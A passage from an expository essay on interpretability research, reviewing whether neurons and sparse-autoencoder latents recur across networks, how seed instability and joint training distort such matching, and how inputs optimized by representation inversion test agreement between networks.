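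The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 in both language and vision. A network with ten times as many neurons would have three to five times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would fall to between a third and a half of its earlier value. The trend also held for neurons that recurred in three families. The fits are very close (R² around 0.99), but some of the curves have only three points, which a power law can easily fit well. The six-point curve for Pythia and OPT is more convincing.

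Bigger networks also have more neurons to compare, which could alone produce more matches. Dravid and colleagues ruled this out with two tests. In untrained networks, they found few matches, and the number did not consistently increase with network size. In trained networks, they shuffled one network's activations so that each neuron kept its usual range of values but the values no longer corresponded to the right inputs. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no consistent increase. The neurons in these remaining pairs had no real relationship, which shows that a mutual match does not guarantee one.

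The list of matched neurons also depends on the inputs used for matching. When the researchers matched two recognition networks on real photographs and then on generated pictures, the generated pictures gave 93% as many matches, but only about 80% of the neurons that appeared on either list appeared on both. The generator was built to imitate photographs, so this was a mild change in inputs. Images from activation maximization are much further from photographs, and none of these studies checked whether matched neurons still respond similarly to them.

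The one exception was DINOv3, a family of image networks trained without labels, which showed no steady growth in shared neurons, although its predecessor DINOv2 did. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is an addition to DINOv3's training that constrains its intermediate activations. If they are right, changing the training method can alter which neurons recur even when the visual world stays the same, as we would expect from Kulveit's comparison with convergent evolution.

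### Why some features get their own neuron

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model of scarce neurons. A network with N neurons has to represent more than N features, so most neurons carry a mixture of several. Rank the features by how much they help the network's predictions, and suppose that the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let sᵣ be the feature's *isolation*, the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance of everything else in that neuron. The network then chooses the isolations to maximize

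Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

Because of the logarithm, isolating a messy feature better helps more than further isolating a clean one. The constraint makes the total available isolation proportional to the number of neurons, with κ as the constant of proportionality.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, since otherwise the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. That extra isolation is worth r^(−β)/(1 + sᵣ), so 1 + sᵣ has to be proportional to r^(−β). The solution is

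sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero for every feature beyond it. Putting this back into the constraint shows that in large networks r₀ grows like N^(1/β). So does the number of features above any fixed level of isolation, which are the ones that another network's neurons can match. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

Suppose β = 2 and the cutoff is at rank 100. The 10th most important feature then has an isolation of 99, and the 50th has an isolation of 3. If the rest of the mixture differs randomly between two networks, the model predicts that their neurons for the same feature will correlate at s/(1 + s), which is 0.99 for the 10th feature and 0.75 for the 50th. With about four times as many neurons, the cutoff moves to rank 200. Twice as many features now reach a correlation of 0.75, and the correlation for the 50th rises to 0.94. Shared neurons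 become more numerous and cleaner, but the number of less important features that stay mixed together also grows.

This supports the selection claim, if it is true. The model assumes that the rest of each neuron's mixture is entirely model-specific error, so choosing neurons that agree would mean choosing more accurate ones. But the tongue neurons suggest that real networks have shared error too. Dravid and colleagues reproduced the predicted scaling in simulations, but they built the simulated networks to have independent mixtures.

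Features that recur across models may also be the easiest to learn, and the easiest features aren't necessarily the most reliable. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on artificial data in which two features each predicted the correct label some of the time. A single layer could compute the easy feature, while the hard one needed several. When the easy feature was right 80% of the time and the hard one 90%, the networks relied more on the easy one, so matching features across them would show a shared reliance on the less accurate feature.

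Their image experiments support the same conclusion. On a whole-layer similarity score related to CKA, pairs of networks trained to recognize shapes scored 0.62, compared with 0.41 for pairs trained on textures, which were harder to learn. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62, so some of the resemblance between networks exists before training.

### The selectivity confound

A *selective* neuron responds to one coherent thing. In the capacity model, the features that recur are those with the most selective neurons, and measurements on real networks show the same pattern.

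Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Many respond to one word, one letter of the alphabet or one kind of text, such as medical abstracts. The activations of non-universal neurons mostly follow a bell curve.

Dravid and colleagues found that the difference between shared neurons and the rest grows with model size. In the language models, they measured how concentrated each neuron's output is on a few words. This concentration rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For vision, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated a neuron and had it judge whether a single visual feature explained them all. In larger networks, more of the shared neurons passed this test and fewer of the others did. GPT-5.4's judgments are imperfect,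 but in a separate check it predicted which new pictures would activate a neuron with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Shared neurons also seem to be more important to the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that they tend to have larger weights. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably improve the network's predictions enough to offset the penalty. Nandan and colleagues set neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the roughly 5% that were universal changed the predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. The gap is surprisingly large and comes from one small model, so its exact size may not be reliable.

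The obvious experiment is therefore misleading. Suppose someone picks 100 shared neurons and 100 others at random, runs activation maximization on each, and asks people whether the images show what the neuron is supposed to detect. The shared neurons would probably score higher even if sharing itself made no difference, because a typical unshared neuron might respond to cat faces, car hoods and a certain shade of orange. No single description fits such a neuron, so it has no clear target score, and an image that excites it strongly may look like nonsense without exploiting any error.

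Pairing neurons one by one can also miss a feature that both networks represent if neither has a neuron that responds only to that feature. Suppose one network has a neuron that responds equally to peppers and buses, and another has one that responds equally to peppers and dogs. Both networks represent peppers, but the two neurons correlate at only about 0.5 if peppers, buses and dogs vary independently.

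One experiment by Dravid and colleagues comes close to the comparison we want. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, they chose one shared neuron and one unshared neuron from the same layer, both of which seemed to respond to JavaScript. They ranked a large collection of functions in six programming languages by each neuron's activation, then kept the highest-scoring functions until they had as much code as the collection's JavaScript portion, about 6% of the total. The activation was the proxy score, and the target was whether the code was actually JavaScript. About 98% of the code selected using the shared neuron was JavaScript, compared with about 9% for the unshared neuron and 6% for a random sample.

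The difference is very large and in the direction the conjecture predicts, but it comes from a single pair of neurons. The search also only chose among existing functions, so it could not construct strange new ones. And the unshared neuron was less selective to begin with. It responded to web programming more broadly, including a lot of PHP, another language, and that is enough to explain the result whether or not sharing matters.

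A fair comparison needs unshared neurons that are as selective as the shared ones, and preferably similar in depth, how often they activate, and how much they affect the output. The capacity model has no such neurons, because isolation determines both how selective a neuron is and how well it matches. That link is probably looser in real networks, where GPT-5.4 judged that some unshared neurons responded to a single feature. Some of those may be duplicates left unmatched because a near-identical neighbor was matched instead, as in the pepper example, so an experimenter would have to check their highest correlation with any neuron in the other network before calling them model-specific.

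## Finding shared features with sparse autoencoders

Matching neurons one by one misses any feature that a network spreads over several neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A number called a *latent* gives each direction's strength for the current input. Researchers can match latents across models much as they match neurons, and latents often have clearer meanings than neurons do. But randomness in SAE training can make a shared feature look model-specific, and training one SAE on several models at once can cause the opposite error.

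### How SAE training works

Let h be the list of activations in one layer of a model for one token. The SAE computes

z = g(Eh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F + c

The matrix E and the offset b make up the encoder, which turns h into F latents. The function g sets most of them to zero and keeps the rest positive. The decoder multiplies each latent zᵢ by its direction dᵢ, then sums the results and adds an offset c. F is usually much larger than the number of activations. For example, an SAE for GPT-2 might have 16,384 latents to describe 768 activations.

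Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F)

averaged over many tokens. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term, known as an L1 penalty, charges the SAE for every active latent, and α sets the price. Without it, the SAE could use thousands of latents a little for every token, and no single latent would have to mean anything. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening their directions. A TopK SAE has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest latents for each token.

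Suppose peppers and buses both raise one neuron's activation, but peppers raise a second neuron's activation while buses lower it. An SAE can learn one direction for peppers (both neurons up) and another for buses (the first up, the second down). We could then match the pepper latent to a pepper latent in another network, even if neither network has a neuron specific to peppers.

### Matching separately trained SAEs

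Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model will list their latents in different orders, so we have to work out which ones correspond. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Here are made-up cosines between three latents from one SAE (A, B and C) and three from another (P, Q and R):

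| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

If we match the most similar pair first, A goes with P, which leaves B with Q and C with R, for a total similarity of 1.60. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, in this case A–Q, B–P and C–R, at 2.13. We could check all six pairings of three latents by hand, but the algorithm also finds the best pairing for tens of thousands of latents without trying every possible pairing. It matches every latent, even if the match is poor, so we still need a threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.7, only A and B count as shared.

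Mutual nearest neighbors with K = 1 would instead reject B and accept the weak match between C and R.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs find the same features every time. They trained two SAEs on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match the two SAEs' latents, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, and called a latent shared if it got the same partner both times with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, about 30% of 131,000 latents were shared.

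Both runs used the same model, so differences between models can't explain why the other 70% of latents went unmatched. Someone who trained one SAE on each of two models and then matched the latents could therefore label most of them model-specific even if the models were identical.

The share of latents found in only one SAE falls slowly as more seeds are added. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap between seeds fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active per token, and it rose with longer training.

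Many unmatched latents still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description of it predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1), but its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

The number of matches also depends on whether we use signed or absolute cosine similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value, so two opposite directions count as a match. Keeping the sign is better for our purposes because latents can't be negative, so opposite directions represent opposite changes in the model.

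### What an unstable latent represents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears in other SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, took one as the reference, and compared each of its latents with those in the other 95. A latent's estimated *reappearance probability* is the fraction of those 95 SAEs that contain a latent with a decoder cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. For example, a latent with a match in 76 of them has an estimated probability of 76/95, or 0.8. They matched each latent to its closest counterpart, but one-to-one pairing with the Hungarian algorithm gave almost the same set of matched latents.

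About 52% of the latents reappeared at least 95% of the time, and about 10% reappeared at most 5% of the time. The average latent reappeared about 75% of the time, so we would expect any two of these SAEs to have about 75% of their latents in common. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the dictionary was half the size, the model was different and the encoders didn't have to match.

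The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of SAE. With about 60 latents active per token, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in an SAE with the L1 penalty, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE. However, the L1 SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. Training a TopK SAE for longer reduced the unstable share only to about 8%, where it leveled off.

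A latent that fails to reappear may still represent something real. If a model packs a group of related features into a single plane of its activation space, many different sets of directions describe that plane about equally well, so each SAE may learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one seed also span much the same region as those from another. Some unstable latents may have other causes, but failing to find a latent's counterpart in another SAE is poor evidence that the feature is absent.

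Recurrence is still evidence about the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed. Automatically written descriptions of those latents could still score highly, so a high score alone doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned.

Like shared and unshared neurons, stable and unstable latents differ in ways that would confound a comparison. Stable latents activate more than twice as often as unstable ones and contribute far more to the reconstruction. Unstable latents tend to respond to surface details, and their descriptions mention substrings (fragments of words) 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

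### Matching latents across models

Cosine similarity is no longer reliable when the SAEs belong to different models. The models may have different numbers of activations, and even if the numbers match, the 12th activation in one model has no particular connection to the 12th in the other. If two models represent peppers the same way except for a rotation, their pepper directions could still have a cosine near 0.

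The usual solution is to correlate activations on the same inputs. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) ran a million tokens through Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size. Unlike Pythia, Mamba carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent, and the average was 0.74. In two easier comparisons, the average was 0.76 with a second Pythia model trained from another seed and 0.81 with new SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

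Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation therefore appears when only the SAE seed changes. A new SAE seed lowers the average correlation by 0.19, a new model seed by another 0.05, and a new architecture by only another 0.02. These are differences between averages and may not hold for an individual latent. Both architectures were also trained on the same text, which probably increases their agreement. Without a comparison between SAE seeds, researchers are still likely to mistake a lot of SAE noise for differences between models.

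Wang and colleagues found correspondences between Pythia and Mamba using SAEs, but almost no similarity when they correlated Pythia's neurons with Mamba's activations directly.

However, pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features that responded to a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Latents for more complex themes usually correlated at between 0.3 and 0.8, often because two latents responded to the same theme but activated most strongly on different examples. A strict correlation threshold would therefore classify simple features as shared and complex ones as model-specific. The difference in strongest examples could also be a problem for optimization, which searches for the inputs that activate a latent most.

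### Training one dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train a single dictionary on all the models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the *crosscoder*, which reconstructs several sets of activations from one list of latents. For models A and B, each latent zᵢ has a single value but two decoder directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. A standard version minimizes

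‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The directions can have any length here. If latent i doesn't help to reconstruct model B, the penalty shrinks dᵢᴮ toward zero. Researchers therefore usually judge sharing by relative length:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means that only model A uses the latent, a value near 0 means that only model B does, and a latent with a value near 0.5 counts as shared.

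*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth et al., 2025) applied a similar idea to three image networks: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. Each training step encodes one randomly chosen network's activations into latents, then uses those latents to reconstruct the activations of all three. Ordinary SAEs explained about 80% of the variance for DINOv2 and about 70% for the other two. In the joint dictionary, latents from each network explained some of the variance in the other two, but less than in the network they came from.

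Two metrics measured sharing between the networks. *Firing entropy* reaches its maximum of 1 when a latent activates equally often in every network, as more than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents did. But a latent could activate on 500 image patches in each network without any patch activating it in all three. The *co-fire proportion* is the share of a latent's activations that occur on patches where all three networks activate it. It showed much less sharing, at 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

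Thasarathan and colleagues compared the joint dictionary with separately trained SAEs and found that only 23% to 38% of the joint dictionary's latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. That may be partly right, but SAEs trained on the same network with different random seeds also learn many different latents, so seed instability could explain much of the mismatch.

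*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. About half the time during training, the method rescales the four models' latents to a common size, adds them and keeps the latents with the highest totals. The rest of the time, it picks one model at random and uses that model's selection of latents for all four. An additional loss term rewards latents from one model for reconstructing the activations of the others.

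Separate SAEs explained 83.1% of the variance on average, and SharedSAE explained 80.3% when each model selected its own latents. On the same four models, the Universal SAE method explained 76.0% and a crosscoder explained 57.4%.

Selecting latents jointly exaggerates agreement because it forces every model to use the same latents, so Ognev and colleagues also tested the models with each selecting its own. An earlier joint method called SPARC had higher correlations under joint selection, but SharedSAE did better when the models selected separately. In that test, SharedSAE's latents had a median correlation of 0.785 between models, and all four models shared an average of 59 of the 128 latents each selected for a token.

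The training still rewards some of this agreement, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge. For a harder test, they trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and attached the fourth by training only a new encoder and decoder. On average, the fourth model's reconstruction was 97.9% as good as with its own SAE, and its latents correlated with the other models' latents just as well as in joint training. The frozen latents couldn't change to suit the fourth model, although its encoder learned partly from the original models' selections.

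The evidence that the models use these latents in the same way is weaker. Scores for a latent's effect on the output correlated at only 0.48 between models.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) maps the models into a common space before training an SAE. Each model gets a small encoder and decoder into a space with 3,072 dimensions. These are trained to preserve the model's activations, to reconstruct one model's activations from another's position in the space, and to place the same text from different models close together. The space preserved about 99% of the variance for the four models it was built on, but only 73% for OLMo-2-7B, which was added later and has 4,096 activations per layer.

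The SAE trained on this space has 32,768 latents and keeps 32 of them active at a time. Given the same text, any two models shared about 24 of the 32 active latents, including pairs with OLMo, whose activations were not used to train the SAE.

The mapping had already pulled the models' positions together, and an SAE that gets nearly the same input twice will activate nearly the same latents, so this agreement is less surprising than it seems. Kim and colleagues also included only models that passed a preliminary alignment test, in which each model matched either at least 90% of texts correctly or at most 5%. The results may not apply to the models that failed. Any features unique to OLMo could also be in the 27% of its variance that the common space loses.

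### How joint training creates false sharing

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a crosscoder on two small language models. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Both trained independently on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. Many latents counted as shared by relative length, but their directions in the two models had cosines near 0.

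Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models had in common. They then forced a fixed group of latents to have the same direction in both models. Their best version explained about 87% of the variance and labeled 18,940 latents shared, 3,226 dense-only and 910 mixture-only. The forced latents necessarily had cosines near 1, but the other latents in the shared range still didn't have high cosines, and some pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models.

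The low cosines don't prove that the sharing was false, because independently trained models need not use the same coordinates. But they do show a weakness in judging by length, which only checks that a latent helps reconstruct both models' activations. For example, if peppers usually appear against green leaves, one latent could represent the peppers in model A and the leaves in model B, and still reconstruct both models' activations fairly well. A search that maximized this latent could then produce a pepper in one model and leaves in the other.

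Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, studied the problem with artificial data, where they knew which concepts the models shared. They scrambled model B's coordinates to imitate a different architecture. Crosscoders consistently learned the concepts unique to one model later than the shared ones. Reserving some latents for each model helped find more of the unique concepts but usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts labeled as unique. The experimenter also chooses the number of reserved latents, so that number doesn't measure how many unique features a model has.

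They also checked the labels without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map between the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and used it to translate a latent's direction from one model to the other. They then added the original direction to one model's activations and the translated direction to the other's, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the resulting answers were. By this measure, the reserved latents were more often unique to their model than the most one-sided latents from a standard crosscoder.

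One Qwen latent controlled how closely answers followed Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one Llama latent controlled claims of American exceptionalism. Such features are model-specific but clearly not noise, like the concept of snow in Wentworth's example.

Other model-specific latents are much messier. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the latents a crosscoder assigns to a single model tend to activate often and respond to unrelated things. The result of comparing shared and model-specific features could therefore depend on the method used to find the model-specific ones.

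### Massive activations

In many language models, a few activations are enormous on certain tokens, so a single direction can account for nearly all the variance in a layer. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this share reached 99.9% in the models they examined. They ranked SAE latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

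This happens because an SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction in many ways. Suppose it has to reconstruct (10, 0, 0). It could use one latent with direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 10. It could also use two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with activation 8.33, because their second entries cancel. An SAE with a different seed might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). All three solutions are essentially perfect, but a latent from one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with a latent from the other.

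TopK training doesn't favor the single latent over a pair if the SAE has latents to spare. The L1 penalty does, because the activations in each pair add up to 16.7, compared with 10 for the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another seed rose from 6% to 95%. Removing the dominant direction before training raised that share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Crosscoders had the same problem, and the same fix raised their share from 3–4% to 83–93%.

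If an experimenter sorted each model's most important latents by whether they recur in other models, the model-specific group would be full of these fragments. The fragments have no clear meaning on their own, so we would learn little about model-specific features by maximizing them.

The fragments make up only about 1% of latents, and removing the dominant direction still leaves the overall sharing rate between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore don't explain most seed instability. The rarity of the fragments probably also explains why Gerasimov and colleagues found stable latents to be more important, since they compared random samples of latents rather than the top-ranked ones.

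The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction figures. If it accounts for a fraction w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A joint dictionary could likewise seem nearly complete while missing much of what the models represent. Kim and colleagues avoid this by first rescaling the activations so that no direction dominates, but their percentages aren't directly comparable with those from methods that skip this step.

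### A rule for labeling features

The following rule combines these checks. It is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. Train about ten SAEs on each model, changing only the seed. Either remove any dominant direction beforehand or discard latents whose squared cosine with it is 0.01 or more. Also discard latents that never activate.
2. Keep a latent only if nearly every other SAE on the same model contains a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.
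3. For each latent that remains, find the latent in every other model whose activations correlate with it most strongly, searching all of that model's SAEs.
4. Recompute those correlations on new data without changing the partners. Label the latent shared if the correlations are still high in every model.
5. Label it model-specific only if the correlations are low in every other model and a linear map from those models' activations can't predict it either. Leave everything in between unlabeled.

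Checking features across SAE seeds before checking them across models removes the largest source of disagreement that Wang and colleagues found. Ten SAEs are safer than five because a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.5 has a 6% chance of appearing in all four other SAEs when there are five, and a 0.2% chance of appearing in all nine others when there are ten. The linear map in step 5 is for features that another model represents with a different set of directions.

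Checking matches on new data is important because the search covers so many candidates that some will correlate by chance. Wang and colleagues compared each Pythia latent with about 590,000 Mamba latents. With only 1,000 inputs and normally distributed activations, the best match among that many unrelated candidates would have a correlation of about 0.15. The problem is worse for latents that rarely activate. If two latents each activate only once in the sample, on the same token, they correlate perfectly. Most such coincidences disappear on new data.

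The new data should preferably come from a different source. Ognev and colleagues built their dictionary from educational web pages and found that their measures of sharing hardly changed on Wikipedia. But the new data shouldn't include optimized inputs. If we chose shared features partly because they still agree under optimization, they would look robust by definition, and we couldn't learn whether agreement on ordinary inputs predicts robustness.

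## Inputs optimized against one model and shown to others

The matching rules described so far use ordinary inputs, so they don't test whether two features still agree on optimized inputs. Several groups have tested this for whole networks by optimizing inputs against one network and then showing them to other networks or to people. When the optimization targets a late layer of an ordinarily trained network, people almost never recognize the result, and other networks often don't either. Much of what the optimization exploits therefore seems specific to one network. But none of the experiments separated shared features from model-specific ones.

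### Representation inversion

Most of these experiments use *representation inversion*. The experimenter gives a network a photograph and records the activations A of one layer. A search then starts from random pixels and adjusts them to minimize

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the same layer's activations for the synthetic image. As in activation maximization, the search follows the gradient and leaves the weights alone. The finished image is a *model metamer*. It produces nearly the same activations as the photograph but is free to differ from it in every other way, and any difference that remains is one the layer ignores. Researchers call such an ignored difference an *invariance* of the network.

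In a two-pixel example, the original picture has brightness values of 0.6 and 0.4, and network A computes their sum, 1.0. The search for a metamer, a different picture that gives A the same output, starts from random values of 0.1 and 0.3. Both pixels affect the sum equally, so the search raises each by 0.3 and stops at 0.4 and 0.6. But a network B that subtracts the second pixel from the first gives 0.2 for the original and −0.2 for the metamer. That difference is left over from the starting noise, because raising both pixels equally doesn't change it.

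The same thing happens in real networks. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) started the search from a photograph of a different category than the target, instead of from noise. With ordinary networks, the finished images looked almost identical to the starting photographs, even though their activations matched those of the target photographs.

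Inversion only aims for feature values that a real photograph produced, whereas activation maximization can push a feature to values that no photograph produces. An unrecognizable metamer therefore has an ordinary proxy score, even though its pixels are far from those of any photograph. Stopping a search as soon as it reaches an ordinary score would not be enough to prevent spurious solutions.

### Measuring shared invariance

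Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, turned inversion into a similarity score called STIR (similarity through inverted representations). To compute it, take a batch of photographs X and invert each one through network A. This gives a second batch, X′, that A barely distinguishes from the first. Then give both batches to network B and compare B's two sets of activations using CKA, the whole-layer similarity score:

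STIR(B | A) = the average of CKA(B(X), B(X′)) over repeated batches

A score near 1 means B also responds to the metamers much as it does to the photographs. CKA usually compares A's activations with B's on the same photographs, without any optimized inputs.

Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet18s, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In each of the first two pairs in the table, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. Some networks had *adversarial training*, which means making a small change to each training photograph, chosen to cause a mistake, and training the network to give the right label anyway. The scores are for the last layer before the output. For the worst-case column, the researchers searched for inputs that would separate the two networks.

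| Pair | Inputs optimized against | CKA on photographs | STIR | Worst-case STIR | Same label from both networks on the STIR inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard networks | Second network | 0.967 | 0.605 | 0.085 | 52% |
| | First network | 0.967 | 0.562 | 0.064 | 35% |
| Two adversarially trained networks | Second network | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.096 | 89% |
| | First network | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.078 | 90% |
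| One of each | Standard network | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.054 | 14% |
| | Adversarially trained network | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.070 | 56% |

The two standard networks had the same architecture, training data and objective, so they should agree more than most pairs. Their representations of photographs were very similar, with a CKA of 0.967. But they gave the same label to only 52% of the images optimized against one of them and 35% of those optimized against the other.

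CKA also ranks the first two pairs in the wrong order for predicting agreement under optimization. The adversarially trained networks have a slightly lower CKA on photographs (0.937) but agree far more on optimized inputs. They are also less accurate. In a related comparison, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95% to about 80%.

The label column is a useful check on STIR. CKA subtracts each neuron's average before comparing activations, so if every metamer shifted B's activations by the same amount, STIR would still be 1, but the labels would probably change. In this experiment, the two measures broadly agree.

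The worst-case search is a version of an idea from Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*. Two models can make similar predictions on ordinary inputs, so Golan and colleagues pitted them against each other on inputs designed to make them disagree. To get such an input from a photograph x, Nanda and colleagues minimized

‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ − ‖B(x′) − B(x)‖

which keeps A's activations close to those for the photograph while driving B's as far away as possible. Every pair then scored below 0.1, including the adversarially trained ones. The search did have to alter the images about twice as much to separate the adversarially trained networks (an average distance of 16 to 17, compared with 8.6 for the standard pair).

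The worst-case scores are too pessimistic for our purposes. A search that maximizes a feature in network A uses no information about B and does not aim to make the two networks disagree, so we would expect results closer to the ordinary STIR scores. Still, the low worst-case scores show that high similarity on photographs does not guarantee agreement on all inputs. Even the most similar networks in this experiment had many inputs that only one of them responded to.

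Nanda and colleagues also found that shared invariance in standard networks was highest in the early layers and fell with depth, while adversarial training kept it high in every layer. Shared invariance rose as the networks trained on more data, then leveled off. Networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, shared more invariance with each other than with networks that lacked them.

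STIR scores also depended on the method of adversarial training. Three methods gave ResNet18s similar accuracy and resistance to small changes, but most pairs trained by different methods scored only around 0.5, though scores were much higher for another architecture, VGG16. This result and the effect of residual connections fit Kulveit's comparison with convergent evolution, because what two networks ignore depends partly on how people built and trained them.

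### Why similarity on photographs is misleading

Different features often appear together in photographs. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of eyes and ears. Suppose network A has a neuron for cats' eyes and network B has one for cats' ears. If every cat photograph shows both, the two neurons activate on the same photographs and their correlation is 1. Any matching rule based on those photographs would treat them as the same feature. But a search for an image that maximizes A's neuron need not produce ears, and B's neuron would stay inactive on an image of only eyes.

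*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), the paper behind that post, found that this effect makes networks look considerably more alike than they are. The similarity between architectures dropped when measured on inverted images, which contain only what a network responds to.

More photographs wouldn't solve the problem if eyes and ears appeared together in all of them. Nanda and colleagues argue more generally that an invariance is a causal claim about what happens when the input changes, so observations of unchanged inputs can't settle it. They add that sharing can go in one direction only. A network that gives the same output for everything ignores every change that any other network ignores, but other networks may not ignore every change that it does. Ordinary CKA gives both directions the same score, so it can't measure this difference.

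Agreement between networks on photographs and on optimized inputs can move in opposite directions. Klabunde and colleagues compared networks trained to resist adversarial changes of different sizes. As those changes got larger, agreement between the networks rose on inverted images, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but fell on ordinary photographs.

Lower accuracy may explain part of the disagreement on photographs, since networks that make more mistakes have more ways to differ, but it can't explain all of it. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, accuracy fell but agreement rose above that of standard networks. The layer below had apparently learned similar things in each network, which the original final layers used differently. A matching rule applied to the networks' outputs would have missed that similarity.

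These results compare networks with different training, whereas the conjecture compares features within a network. The features that match best on photographs may also match best on optimized inputs, even though this doesn't hold for whole networks. But a correlation on photographs can't establish that, and the eyes-and-ears example shows how even a perfect correlation could mislead.

### Showing the inputs to people

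STIR compares networks only with each other, so two networks that shared an error would get a high score. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) also asked people what the metamers showed. Their answers give an independent target score.

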